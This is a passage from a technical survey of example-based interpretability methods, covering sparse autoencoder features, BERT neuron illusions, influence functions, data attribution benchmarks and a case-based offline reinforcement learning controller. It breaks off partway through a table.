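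Photographs had some advantage in these tests because the new images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues defend that choice by arguing that people need to understand how models respond to real images. The bigger limitation is that the two new photographs came from opposite extremes of the unit's range, which made the task as easy as possible. When Zimmermann and colleagues used less extreme photographs, performance fell sharply. Top examples therefore help people recognise other extreme cases but are a poor guide to how the unit responds to ordinary images.

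### The interpretability illusion in BERT

The choice of dataset can change what a feature appears to mean. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined the 768 numbers, or neurons, that represent a whole sentence in the final layer of BERT, an early language model. In a set of questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with a date and described historical events. In novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

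The researchers then had annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without telling them which sets were top-activating and which were random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and in only 14% of the random sets. But the patterns depended on the dataset, and the average neuron had 2.5 different patterns across four datasets. Patterns were just as common for directions chosen at random, appearing in 82% of the sets. A clear pattern among the top examples is therefore weak evidence that the model uses that neuron or direction to represent anything specific.

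The geometry of the latent space explains much of this. BERT places sentences with similar meanings close together, and each dataset occupies its own region. Suppose Quora has groups of questions about songs at (3, 1) and recipes at (0, 2), while Wikipedia has groups of sentences about battles at (2, −3) and rivers at (−1, 0). Sorting by the first value puts songs at the top in Quora and battles at the top in Wikipedia, even if that value represents neither topic. Annotators also contributed, because some found patterns much more readily than others.

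Some neurons did have a stable meaning. In any one dataset, for 23–30% of the pairs of a neuron and a common word, the word became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose. Only 1.9% of pairs showed this pattern in all four datasets, though that is still far more than chance would produce. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend checking every interpretation on several datasets, which also applies to SAE features.

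### Texts that fit but do not activate the feature

A feature that activates only on texts about watermelons may still fail to activate on many of them. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) defines a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it activates on texts similar to the examples that activate it.

1. Collect 15 short excerpts that activate the feature: the ten strongest and five others, chosen at random with a preference for stronger activations.
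2. Ask a language model to write ten new texts like them, without giving it a description of the feature.
3. Run the new texts through the original model and the SAE.
4. Calculate the share of the new texts that activate the feature.

Leaving out the description rules out a bad description as the cause of a low score. The new texts could still have been too different from the examples, so human annotators compared 62 texts that failed to activate a feature with examples that did. They rated 79% of these texts "indistinguishable" from the examples, close to the 83% for texts that did activate the feature.

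The main test used an SAE with about a million features, trained on a middle layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B. Tian and colleagues found 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, meaning that a language model could predict the feature's activations well from a description of it. Of these, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. Some of the 82 may have scored low by chance, because the test used only ten texts per feature. A feature that activates on 70% of fitting texts would score 0.5 or less about 15% of the time, but it would almost never score 0.2 or less, so chance is a less likely explanation for the 23.

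Those features had already passed a filter that removed 79% of the original sample. To pass, a feature had to activate at least 15 times in two million tokens and still activate on shortened excerpts. The results provide little evidence about rare features or features that depend on a long context.

Average sensitivity was also lower in larger SAEs, at 0.85–0.87 for those with a million features compared with 0.92–0.94 for those with about 65,000. One possible reason is feature absorption, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists among the known failure modes of SAEs. Because training favours using few features at once, a general feature for mathematics may stay inactive when a narrower one for algebra is active. This might happen more often in a larger SAE, which has room for more narrow features. The top examples of the mathematics feature would not show that it misses algebra.

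### What a feature does when it is active

Activating examples show when a feature is active but not how it affects the output. Liu and Deng instead work out a feature's likely effects from the weights of the SAE and the language model, without running the model on any text.

The calculation is simplest just before the last layer, which multiplies the representation h by a matrix A to give the scores Ah. If the feature's direction is d, an activation of z adds zd to the rebuilt representation, which adds z × Ad to the scores. The largest entries of Ad show which tokens the feature makes more likely. For one feature of Gemma-2-9B, the top tokens are variants of "trust", "distrust" and "mistrust". The full method also applies the model's normalisation step before multiplying by A. For a feature in an earlier layer, the result is only a prediction, because later layers can change what the feature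 adds.

Liu and Deng call a feature semantic if its ten top tokens have similar spellings and similar representations in the model, and if its effect is concentrated on a few tokens. On average across layers, 24% of features in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B qualified. These percentages depend heavily on the thresholds, which they set at the median of one layer. A feature that promoted "dog", "cat" and "horse" could also fail the spelling test despite having an obvious meaning. The pattern across layers is more informative because it barely changed when the thresholds did. In Llama-3.1-8B, almost no features in the early layers qualified, but more than half did in the final layer.

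To check the predictions, the researchers set a semantic feature's activation to zero and measured how much the score of its top token changed. They compared this with removing a non-semantic feature that was active at the same place and had a direction of similar length. Across the layers they tested, the semantic feature had the larger effect in 88–100% of pairs. Other features mainly affected attention, which moves information between tokens, and a list of a feature's top examples can't show which of these roles it has.

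Features that predict an outcome may also have little effect on it. Nourbakhsh and colleagues searched two Gemma 3 models for SAE features whose activations predicted wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. Many of these features tracked the format of the prompt or the letter of the correct option. The researchers filtered those out and changed the activations of the rest. This shifted the models' preferences between answers more than changing random features did, but rarely changed which answer they chose.

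### Clusters of training words as latent concepts

Another approach is to define a concept directly as a group of stored examples. LACOAT, which Yu, Dalvi and colleagues (2024) introduce in *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*, groups words from the training data by their latent representations. The word "trump", for example, can fall into different groups when it is a verb and when it is a name. The method has four parts:

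1. Compute the representation of each training word in its sentence, and use hierarchical clustering to sort the representations into 400 or 600 groups. For tasks that label a whole sentence, include the representation the model uses for the sentence.
2. For a new input, use Integrated Gradients to find the tokens that matter most to the prediction.
3. Assign each of those tokens to a group, using a classifier trained on the groups from the first step.
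4. Show members of the group, and ask a language model to describe how they relate to the input.

The classifier in the third step sometimes picks the wrong group. Yu and colleagues tested it on a held-out tenth of the training representations from BERT's last layer. It picked the correct group 84% of the time for a grammar task and 68% for film reviews, and the correct group was among its top five predictions 99% and 94% of the time, respectively. Many groups lie close together in that layer, so a user may see a neighbouring group instead of the right one.

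Four annotators then judged explanations of 50 predictions. By majority vote, the groups of examples helped them understand the prediction in 44 cases, and the written descriptions helped in 17. For the 22 wrong predictions, the examples helped in 17 cases and the descriptions in one. The descriptions often failed because the language model found no relationship.

To test whether a group mattered to the prediction, the researchers averaged its members' representations and subtracted this average from the sentence's representation in the last layer. In the RoBERTa model, this changed 44% of predictions about film reviews and 46% of predictions about toxic comments. Subtracting a random vector of the same length changed less than 1%.

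That comparison may overstate how specific the groups are. For film reviews, the last layer's most important token is usually the one that stands for the whole sentence, so LACOAT assigns that token's representation to a group of similar ones. Subtracting the group's average may leave little of it. Accuracy fell from 96% to 56%, close to chance for two labels. The last layer's groups also mostly contain reviews with the same label, so the average carries general information about the label as well as whatever is distinctive about the group. Subtracting the average of a different group with the same label would be a better comparison. On a third task, which requires comparing two sentences, only 9% of predictions changed. Yu and colleagues suspect that the relevant information for this task is spread over several groups.

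### Building feature directions out of data

Another weakness of SAE features is that they can change when the SAE is retrained. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs on image models several times, changing only the random seed. It paired the directions from two runs one to one, as closely as possible, and averaged the cosine similarity of the pairs. A score of 1 means the runs found the same directions. For DINOv2, a widely used image model, a standard type of SAE scored only 0.54. The paper describes this as roughly half of the concepts surviving and half being new, though many partial matches could produce the same average.

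An ordinary SAE can place its directions anywhere in latent space. An archetypal SAE confines each one to the hull of the data's representations, as SimplEx does with its mixtures. Using every representation would take too much computation, so the practical version first reduces them to 32,000 cluster averages:

D = WC + Λ

Each row of D is a feature direction, each row of C is a cluster average, and each row of W holds the weights for one feature. Λ lets the directions move a limited distance outside the hull. Training adjusts W and Λ but leaves C fixed.

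| Measure on DINOv2 | Standard SAE | Archetypal SAE with Λ |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of directions between runs | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| R² for rebuilding representations | 0.895 | 0.893 |
| Accuracy at separating objects in collages | 0.81 | 0.94 |

The first two rows are for SAEs with 2,000 features. For the last row, Fel and colleagues made images from four objects each and checked whether single features could show which objects were present.

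They also compared feature directions with an image classifier's last-layer weights for each class. In one model, with 32,000 features, the best match for each class had an average similarity of 0.50 for the archetypal SAE and 0.29 for the standard SAE. Some smaller archetypal SAEs did worse than the standard one, depending on how far Λ allowed the directions to move.

The improvement in stability may come partly from how training starts. In the published pseudocode, W starts as an identity matrix and Λ as zero, so the initial directions are the first cluster averages in C. If every run used the same C, they all started from identical directions, while a standard SAE usually starts from random ones. A useful test would be to start a standard SAE from those averages too and measure its stability.

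The weights in W could also explain a feature, because they show which parts of the data make up its direction. But DINOv2 produced more than 250 million representations of image patches, so each cluster average combines about 7,800 of them. Someone would still have to choose a few patches from each cluster to show a user real images. Λ would also account for part of the direction that no mixture of clusters explains.

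## Testing whether the chosen examples are faithful to the model

Every method described so far returns examples for any network, even an untrained one, so a list that looks sensible is only weak evidence that it is faithful to the model. Testing a list requires a specific claim about how its examples relate to the model. The claim that the listed patients are close to a new patient in latent space needs a different test from the claim that the model would have given the new patient a lower risk if it had been trained without them, and one claim can be true when the other is false.

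### What a small residual shows

If the corpus residual is zero, the model's scores for a new patient equal the weighted average of its scores for the chosen patients. Anyone with the network and the corpus can check this. SimplEx achieves high precision with about five examples, so the two are nearly equal for typical test patients.

The prostate network computes a new patient's 50 latent values from his record and its own weights, without using other patients' records. SimplEx compares him with other patients afterwards, so a small residual doesn't show that the network made any such comparison. Nor does it show that the network learned from the chosen patients. A doctor can build a corpus from men she treated after training ended, and a mixture of them may still reproduce the new patient's latent values exactly.

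The weights are not always unique and can even be completely arbitrary. Suppose ten corpus patients and the new patient all have the latent representation h = 1, and five of the ten died. Every set of weights rebuilds the new patient perfectly, so one explanation could consist entirely of patients who died and another entirely of survivors. When the residual is zero, a linear program can find the smallest and largest weight that each example could have without changing the fit. Here they are 0 and 1 for all ten patients, so a doctor who saw these ranges would know not to read much into the weights. Rebuilding a gradient has the same problem, as Schoenegger and Roth acknowledge for their selection relevance score.

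A bad encoder can produce small residuals too. If it gave every input the same representation, every residual would be zero. R² is a safer measure because it compares the error with the spread of the representations, which would be zero in this case.

### Scrambling the weights

If a method gives the same list for every network, the list can't explain any particular one. In *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, Hanawa and colleagues checked for this with a test from research on feature importance:

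1. Score every training example's relevance to a test input, using the trained network.
2. Replace the network's weights with random ones and score the examples again.
3. Compute the rank correlation between the two sets of scores. It should be close to zero.

One study tested whether 14 measures of relevance are faithful to the model, using six datasets, two each of images, text and tables. It repeated each experiment ten times with 500 test inputs. Distance and cosine similarity in the last hidden layer passed, as did all five gradient-based measures, including influence functions. Measures that compare raw inputs failed automatically because they don't use the network. Measures that combine all the hidden layers also failed because their scores changed too little on some datasets.

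A method can fail this test and still be accurate. Random weights can roughly preserve the distances between inputs, so two images that start out close may stay close in an untrained network. A neighbour search that finds them in both the trained and untrained networks is accurate for each, but it shows little about what training added.

Passing is even weaker evidence. A program could seed a random number generator with the network's weights and use it to shuffle the training examples. The resulting lists would explain nothing, even though they would change completely whenever the weights changed.

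### Whether the examples share the input's class

Hanawa and colleagues added two tests of the top-ranked example. In the class test, its label had to match the model's prediction. For the subclass test, they randomly merged a dataset's original classes into two groups and trained a network to tell only the groups apart. The top example had to come from the same original class as the input. If cats and trucks were in one group, for instance, the top example for a cat had to be another cat. They used only inputs that the network had classified correctly and confirmed that the networks still distinguished the original classes internally.

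| Measure of relevance | Random weights | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between raw inputs | Failed | 62% | 64% |
| Distance in the last hidden layer | Passed | 88% | 63% |
| Cosine similarity, all hidden layers | Failed | 87% | 74% |
| Influence functions | Passed | 37% | 31% |
| Inner product of gradients | Passed | 70% | 40% |
| Cosine similarity of gradients | Passed | 99.6% | 75% |

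Influence functions did badly because a few training examples with very large gradients ranked highest for many inputs, regardless of the inputs' class. Cosine similarity avoids this by ignoring gradient length. Hanawa and colleagues recommend it as the only measure that did well on all three tests.

However, Hanawa and colleagues present only the random-weights test as a check on faithfulness. The other two tests concern plausibility, since users may distrust a model that seems to classify an image as a cat because of a training image of a dog. The table supports that distinction, because distance between raw inputs, which does not involve the model, did as well on the subclass test as distance in the last hidden layer. An example can also be influential without sharing the input's class.

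The near-perfect class score for gradient cosine is also partly built in. For the last layer's weights, the cosine splits into two factors, just as the inner product does:

cos(error of the input, error of the example) × cos(h, hₙ)

For the test input, the error is measured against the model's own prediction instead of the true label. With two possible outcomes, errors can point in only two opposite directions, so the first factor is +1 if the training example's label matches the prediction and −1 if it doesn't. The prostate network's latent values are never negative, so neither is the second factor. Every patient with the matching label therefore ranks at least as high as every patient without it, however badly the network has learned. The subclass result is more informative because the errors alone did no better than chance there.

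### Inputs that give the same output

Some networks are designed to give the same output when an input changes in a certain way. A heartbeat classifier, for example, might give the same answer wherever in the cycle a recording starts. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, argue that an explanation of the output should then rely on the same training examples too. They measure this with an invariance score:

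invariance = average over all the permitted changes of cos(e(changed x), e(x))

Here e(x) is the list of importance scores for the training examples, and a result of 1 means that the explanation never changes.

Methods that use the loss, such as influence functions, pass this test automatically because they use the test input only through the gradient of its loss with respect to the weights. If the network's design ensures that two inputs produce the same output at every setting of the weights, their gradients are also the same, so these methods choose the same training examples for both.

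When an input changes in a way that doesn't affect the model's output, methods that use latent representations are certain to give the same explanation only if the chosen layer is also unaffected. Suppose a model takes recordings with two time steps, an early layer leaves them unchanged, and the last layer adds the two values. The recordings (1, 0) and (0, 1) show the same beat starting at different moments, and the model outputs 1 for both. If the training recordings are (2, 0) and (0, 2), a nearest-neighbour search in the early layer returns (2, 0) for the first recording and (0, 2) for the second. In the last layer, both training recordings have the value 2, so they are equally close to either input. SimplEx has the same limitation because its weights depend on where the input lies in the chosen layer.

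Experiments on heartbeats, molecules, three-dimensional shapes, film reviews and pictures of clothing agreed with the theory. But the early layer in the small example does represent the two recordings differently, so the neighbours are accurate about that layer, though it would be a mistake to present them as an explanation of the output.

Crabbé and van der Schaar also show that averaging an explanation over all the permitted changes makes any method invariant. This is useful, but it means a high score is easy to get. A method that always returned the same five examples would score 1. The test also needs a known symmetry, which the prostate records don't have.

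### Removing examples and training again

Removing a training example and retraining the model directly tests a claim about that example's influence. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) compared influence estimates with the results of this leave-one-out test on image classifiers. For each test image, they took the 40 training images with the highest estimated influence, removed them one at a time, and continued training from the existing weights for 6% of the original number of steps.

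The estimates were good for a small network and poor for large ones. On handwritten digits, the rank correlation between the estimates and retraining for the test image with the highest loss was 0.87 for a network with 2,600 weights, 0.51 for one with 44,000, and 0.22 for ResNet-50, a much deeper network. For an image with a middling loss, the correlations were 0.82, 0.29 and 0.19. On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, they were below 0.15 for both test images.

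The retraining results may be part of the problem. When Basu and colleagues trained the ImageNet model for two more passes over the training data without removing any images, the loss on one test image fell by 0.68. The effect of removing one image would be hard to detect among changes that large.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the disagreement into five parts:

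- **Starting point.** Influence functions describe a small move away from the trained weights, but retraining from scratch may lead to a different solution.
- **Damping.** Researchers add a constant to the Hessian so that they can invert it, and this acts as a penalty on moving the weights.
- **Unfinished training.** If training stopped early, retraining also shows the effect of training for longer.
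- **Linear approximation.** The formula treats a curved response as a straight line.
- **Approximate inversion.** Large networks need a shortcut for the inverse Hessian.

Bae and colleagues found that the first three accounted for most of the disagreement on every type of neural network they tested. They call these three "gaps" rather than "errors" because this disagreement comes from asking a different question.

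The earlier least-squares example, in which nine patients with h = 1 died and a tenth with h = 3 survived, shows a possible effect of unfinished training. Suppose training stops at a = 0.4, before reaching the best value of 0.5. If a new patient with h = 1 dies, the squared error of the prediction is 0.36.

| Change in the new patient's error | Without one of the nine | Without the tenth |
|---|---|---|
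| Influence estimate | +0.04 | −0.24 |
| Training continued to the end | −0.08 | −0.36 |
| Prediction-constrained target | +0.04 | −0.32 |

Each of the nine patients raises a, which helps the new patient, so removing one of them should increase the error. But when training continues without him, a rises from 0.4 to 0.47, because training had not converged and the other eight are still raising it. The error falls, which wrongly suggests that the removed patient was harmful. Retraining from scratch for the same number of steps would avoid this problem, but a deep network might then settle on a different solution for reasons that have little to do with the missing patient.

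The last row of the table uses the alternative target that Bae and colleagues propose, the proximal Bregman response function. It starts from the trained weights θ₀ and finds the weights θ that minimise

(1/N) Σ D(new prediction, original prediction) − (1/N) L(removed example) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖²

D measures how far each training prediction has moved. For squared error, it is the squared difference. The second term favours a higher loss on the removed example, and the third penalises large changes to the weights. The table uses λ = 0. The original predictions already minimise D, so further training can't obscure the effect of the removal.

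Influence estimates matched this target far better than they matched retraining. Across five networks trained on handwritten digits, the correlations ranged from −0.55 to 0.45 with retraining from scratch, from −0.28 to 0.51 with retraining from the existing weights, and from 0.81 to 0.99 with this target. The experiments removed only 20 examples per network, so the individual correlations are imprecise, but the difference is too large and consistent to be due to chance.

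Influence functions approximate the chosen target by construction, which explains some of the agreement. The high correlations show that the approximation is accurate, but the target's usefulness depends on the purpose. Bae and colleagues argue that it is good enough for finding mislabelled examples. If a patient withdrew his record and asked whether the model would have made the same prediction without it, answering would require retraining the model.

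*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used the same target for language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the original influence functions as performing poorly in practice, and this target as a classical way to avoid their unrealistic assumptions.

### Predicting the results of many retrainings

Removing a single example may have too small an effect to measure, so Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, remove many at once. Their linear datamodeling score works as follows:

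1. Draw random subsets of the training set, for example 100 subsets that each contain half of it.
2. Train new models on each subset and record their average output for the test input.
3. Predict each output by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in the subset.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the predictions and the real outputs.

Park and colleagues trained five models on each subset to average out random differences between training runs, and repeated the comparison for 2,000 test inputs.

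The ten patients with h = 1, five of whom died, show how a method can pass one test and fail another. A least-squares model fitted to any five of them predicts a risk for the new patient equal to the share of those five who died. A similarity search gives all ten patients the same score, so every subset of five has the same total, and the totals can't predict which subsets lead to a higher risk. Influence functions give +0.05 to each patient who died and −0.05 to each survivor, so a subset with three deaths totals 0.05 and one with a single death totals −0.15. These totals rank the subsets correctly by predicted risk. The similarity search fails this test because its scores don't reflect how retraining changes the prediction, but it passes a test of similarity because the ten neighbours rebuild the new patient's representation perfectly.

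Park and colleagues found a similar result in real networks. Similarity between representations often produced convincing examples but could not meaningfully predict the outputs of retrained models. Their method, TRAK, treats the network as linear in its weights near their trained values, compresses the gradients with random projections, and averages over several models. It predicted outputs about as well as scores fitted directly to thousands of retrained models, with less than a hundredth of the computation. A later theoretical analysis, *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), concludes that the linear approximation causes substantial error but still separates highly influential examples from unimportant ones. Compressing the gradients too much can remove this distinction.

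### Current results for language models

Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, measured the linear datamodeling score for four methods on GPT-2, a small language model that they fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. They used 50 test passages and retrained the model 400 times.

| Method | How it estimates influence | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Differentiates through the whole training run | 0.98 |
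| SOURCE | Divides the run into a few segments and approximates each one | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | Uses an approximate Hessian at a single checkpoint | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | Uses a single checkpoint and compressed gradients | 0.18 |

MAGIC's score shows that predicting the effect of training data is possible in a real language model, so the low scores of methods that use less compute come mostly from their approximations. But MAGIC needs a record of the whole training run. Quirke and colleagues note that for models such as Llama and Qwen, whose developers release only the final weights, MAGIC works only for fine-tuning that users do themselves. A correlation of about 0.2 may be enough to find groups of useful documents, but it is a poor basis for claiming that a particular document mattered most.

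They also tested MAGIC on a model with 7 billion weights by removing the 10% of fine-tuning tokens that MAGIC scored as most influential on a set of biology questions. Retraining without those tokens raised the loss on the questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed random tokens. This supports MAGIC's scores for the tokens as a group, but it doesn't check their order.

Retraining a model hundreds of times takes more compute than most researchers have, so they use tests that need less. The tail-patch test, for example, trains the finished model a little further on the selected examples, like the fine-tuning check described earlier. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) checked its tail-patch results by fully retraining the model without the top 20, 50 or 100 examples, but for only four test samples.

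Other benchmarks test whether a method can find a document known to be the source of an answer. In *DataDignity* (2026), the best of the simpler methods on plainly worded questions was a text search that matched questions and answers to documents. When questions were indirect or contained irrelevant material, even the best of the simpler methods in some conditions put the right document in its top ten less than 15% of the time, while a scoring model trained for the task stayed accurate. These results are useful for tracing sources, but they are not evidence of faithfulness, since a text search can do well without examining the language model.

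Retrieval and retraining can also give different results. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) warns that retraining results vary randomly between runs, so matching them more closely does not guarantee better retrieval.

### Why the scores conflict

Agreement between methods can't show which one is right, because methods that use the same kind of information may make the same errors. In Schoenegger and Roth's comparison of 12 methods, even methods of the same type agreed only moderately in their rankings of the training documents.

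Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that many conflicts between tests arise because explanations often leave open what they claim, not because of measurement errors. To check whether an explanation is accurate, as faithfulness requires, a test designer must therefore choose which comparisons to make, which model responses count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. Different choices can reverse the ranking of two explanations.

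They analyse tests of feature importance and of highlighted passages, but not tests that involve retraining. Their argument still extends to examples. One common test keeps only the highlighted words and checks whether the prediction holds, while another deletes those words and checks whether it changes. Each of the nine patients with h = 1 would give opposite results on the equivalent tests, because he is enough to support a prediction of death but not necessary for it. A model trained on him alone predicts a risk of 1 for the new patient, even higher than the original 0.5, but removing him from the full training set hardly changes the prediction.

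The tests in this section therefore suit different claims:

| Claim | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| The model's scores for this input are a mixture of its scores for these examples | Residual or R², with the range of weights that fit |
| The model represents these examples as the most similar | Distances in a named layer, with random weights as a first check |
| These examples explain an output that stays the same when the input shifts | Invariance score |
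| Users will find the examples sensible | Class and subclass tests |
| Giving this example less weight would change the model's output if its other predictions stayed nearly the same | Prediction-constrained target |
| Training without this example would have changed the output | Repeated retraining without it |
| The scores predict the effect of changing the training set | Linear datamodeling score |
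| This document is the source of the answer | Retrieval with known sources |

Even a precise claim may not determine how to divide credit between examples that act together. Shanklin and colleagues discuss this problem for American lenders, who must tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A method that divides the joint effect equally assigns 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice limited to two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. But correcting either of the first two factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor.

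Measuring the effect of each correction separately would fix that notice, but this method fails when either of two problems is enough to trigger the same penalty. Correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so the method attributes it to neither. The nine patients are similarly interchangeable.

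## A policy that chooses actions by weighing past cases

SimplEx compares a new patient with others only after the prostate network has made its prediction, whereas the Accountable Offline Controller uses the comparison to make the decision. It values each possible action using a weighted mix of the outcomes of past cases, then takes the action with the highest value. The choice is therefore based on those cases and their weights, although a neural network still determines which cases count as similar.

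*Accountability in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Hüyük and colleagues, 2023) designs the controller for offline reinforcement learning, which trains policies to earn as much reward as possible using only previously collected data. Standard methods store what they learn in network weights, so nobody can trace an action to particular records. Sun and colleagues see this as a serious problem in medicine, where doctors should choose a treatment because comparable patients who received it did well.

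### From past records to an action

Each case in the offline dataset consists of an observation, the history that led up to it, the action someone took and the outcome. The outcome is the total reward from that moment on. For a hospital patient, the reward might be one point for each day without complications.

A network first learns to predict the outcome from the other three items. A recurrent layer, which reads a sequence one step at a time, compresses the history. Three more layers produce the belief vector b, and a linear map l turns it into a predicted outcome l(b). The prostate network has the same form, but this network's input includes an action that nobody has taken yet, so a patient has a different belief vector for each treatment under consideration.

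To make a decision, the controller takes these steps:

1. Draw candidate actions at random from the permitted range, usually 100 of them.
2. Compute a belief vector for each candidate, using the current observation and history.
3. Find the d + 1 past cases whose hull contains that vector and has the smallest volume, where d is the number of entries in the vector.
4. Find the corpus weights and the residual, and value the action at Σ wᶜvᶜ, where vᶜ is the outcome of case c.
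5. Discard the actions with large residuals.
6. Take the remaining action with the highest value, and start again at the next moment.

Suppose only two candidates are under consideration:

| Action | Weights | Outcomes of the cases | Value | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 10, 8, 2 | 7.8 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.6, 0.4 | 12, 9 | 10.8 | 2.0 |

B has the higher value, 10.8, but its belief vector is far from the mixture that supports it, so that value applies to a different situation. A residual threshold of 0.5 removes B, so the controller chooses A.

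The implementation uses a quantile instead of a fixed threshold because the typical size of a residual depends on the learned space. A quantile of 0.5 keeps the half of the candidates with the smallest residuals, which would also select A. However, a quantile always keeps at least one candidate, even when all the residuals are large. If the two residuals were 2.0 and 3.0, a fixed threshold of 0.5 would reject both actions and the system could call a doctor. With the quantile, the system would take the action with a residual of 2.0, so a hospital would want a fixed limit as well.

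### Case-based decision theory

Economists had already proposed choosing actions by their results in similar cases. Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Case-Based Decision Theory* (1995), treat remembered cases as the raw material of decisions under uncertainty, and score an act a by

U(a) = Σ (similarity of the past case to the present one) × (utility of its result)

The sum covers only the cases in which someone chose a. The Accountable Offline Controller can also use cases with other actions, because the action is just one of the inputs to the belief vector. It can estimate the value of a 30 mg dose from patients who received 20 mg and 40 mg. It could also estimate the value of oxygen treatment from patients who never had oxygen, if the network placed their belief vectors close enough to the current patient's, though a doctor might find that harder to accept.

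The older theory also adds up the outcomes of similar cases, whereas the controller averages them. Suppose ten equally similar patients took one drug and each gained 1 point, while a single patient took another drug and gained 5. With a similarity of 1 for every patient, the sums are 10 and 5, so the theory favours the first drug. The controller's weights sum to one, which gives 1 and 5, so it would favour the second drug if both mixtures had small residuals. Its choice could therefore depend on one patient who was lucky.

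An untried act scores zero because it has no past cases to sum. A decision maker whose first act scores above zero will therefore keep repeating it, even if an untried act would be better. Gilboa and Schmeidler connect their model to satisficing, which means settling for an option that is good enough, and to aspiration levels, which set what counts as good enough. The controller also favours familiar actions, but it does so by discarding actions with large residuals, regardless of how well the familiar ones turned out.

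### Three errors in the value of an action

Sun and colleagues adapt the bound from SimplEx to give the controller a theoretical guarantee. The adapted bound limits the difference between l(b̂), the network's prediction at the mixture of past cases, and l(b), its prediction at the belief vector. A doctor cares about how far the value on the screen is from what would happen to the patient, and the bound doesn't limit that difference.

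Write V for the true expected outcome of the action. Because l is linear, Σ wᶜl(bᶜ) = l(b̂), and the full error splits into three terms:

Σ wᶜvᶜ − V = Σ wᶜ(vᶜ − l(bᶜ)) + (l(b̂) − l(b)) + (l(b) − V)

Suppose the network predicts outcomes of 8, 7 and 4 for the three cases that support action A, whose actual outcomes were 10, 8 and 2. The mixture of the predictions is 6.9. Suppose also that the network's direct prediction for action A is 6.7 and that the true expected outcome is 5.

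| Source of error | Calculation | Error |
|---|---|---|
| The chosen cases did better than the network predicts | 7.8 − 6.9 | 0.9 |
| The mixture is not exactly at the belief vector | 6.9 − 6.7 | 0.2 |
| The network is wrong about this action | 6.7 − 5 | 1.7 |
| Total | 7.8 − 5 | 2.8 |

The bound applies only to the 0.2. Anyone with the network and the records can also calculate the 0.9, but calculating the 1.7 requires knowing the true expected outcome.

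The first and third terms can partly cancel. If the network's predictions are 2 points too low for every patient of this kind, the recorded outcomes exceed its predictions by 2, and its prediction for the new action is also 2 too low. The mixture of recorded outcomes is then right even though the network is wrong, which is an advantage of using the records.

The drawback is noise, since similar patients may respond differently to the same treatment. If individual outcomes vary independently with a standard deviation of 4, a weighted average of three cases' outcomes, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, has a standard deviation of 4 × √(0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04), or about 2.5. Sun and colleagues advise caution when the outcomes of the chosen cases vary widely.

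Choosing the action with the highest estimated value makes the noise more harmful, because that action's cases often just happened to turn out well. If 50 actions were equally good and their estimates had independent, normally distributed errors, the highest estimate would on average be about 2.2 standard deviations too high. The controller's candidate actions share many cases, so the real effect is probably smaller, but the residual does not measure it.

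The residual also doesn't reveal confounding. If doctors gave oxygen mainly to their sickest patients, and the records don't fully capture how sick those patients were, oxygen will be associated with poor outcomes in the data. The network will learn that association, and the recorded outcomes will be consistent with it. The first term may then be close to zero even though the third is large.

*DITTO* (2024), which describes a tool for planning head and neck cancer treatment, includes a partial remedy. The tool finds past patients whose final-layer representations in its policy model are close to the new patient's. To estimate an outcome, it keeps those whose predicted probability of receiving the treatment is within 0.1 of the new patient's, widening the range in steps of 0.1 until it has at least five treated and five untreated patients. It then compares how common the outcome was in each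 group. This adjusts for differences the model can detect in the records, but not for anything doctors noticed and never wrote down.

The controller also makes the decisions that follow the first action, but each recorded outcome depends on what people did next. The value it assigns to an action therefore estimates what happens when the controller makes one decision and people make the rest.

### Which cases surround a new one

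Sun and colleagues define the smallest hull to determine which cases should count. They prove that it exists and gives a unique set of weights if the belief vector lies inside the hull of the whole offline dataset. They treat vectors outside that larger hull as a separate problem. But step 5 is needed only if some vectors lie outside it, so some of the actions the controller considers may not meet the theorem's condition.

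The proof also has a gap. According to the proof, the d + 1 cases must be affinely independent, because otherwise one would be redundant and the hull would not be the smallest. But the definition uses volume as the measure of size, and points that are not affinely independent have a hull with zero volume, so they would be chosen first under this definition.

If a belief vector is at (1, 0) and three past cases are at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (4, 0), the cases lie on a line, so their triangle has zero area and no triangle can be smaller. Weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 rebuild the vector exactly, and so do weights of 0.75, 0 and 0.25. If the outcomes were 0, 4 and 20, the action would be worth 2 with the first set of weights and 5 with the second. Several flat triangles may also tie for the smallest area. Exact alignment should be rare in a large, varied dataset, and a rule for breaking ties, such as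 using the fewest cases, would fix the proof.

Nearly flat hulls are a more practical concern. Suppose the belief vector is at (0, 0) and there are two triangles around it:

| Corners of the triangle | Area | Distance to the farthest case |
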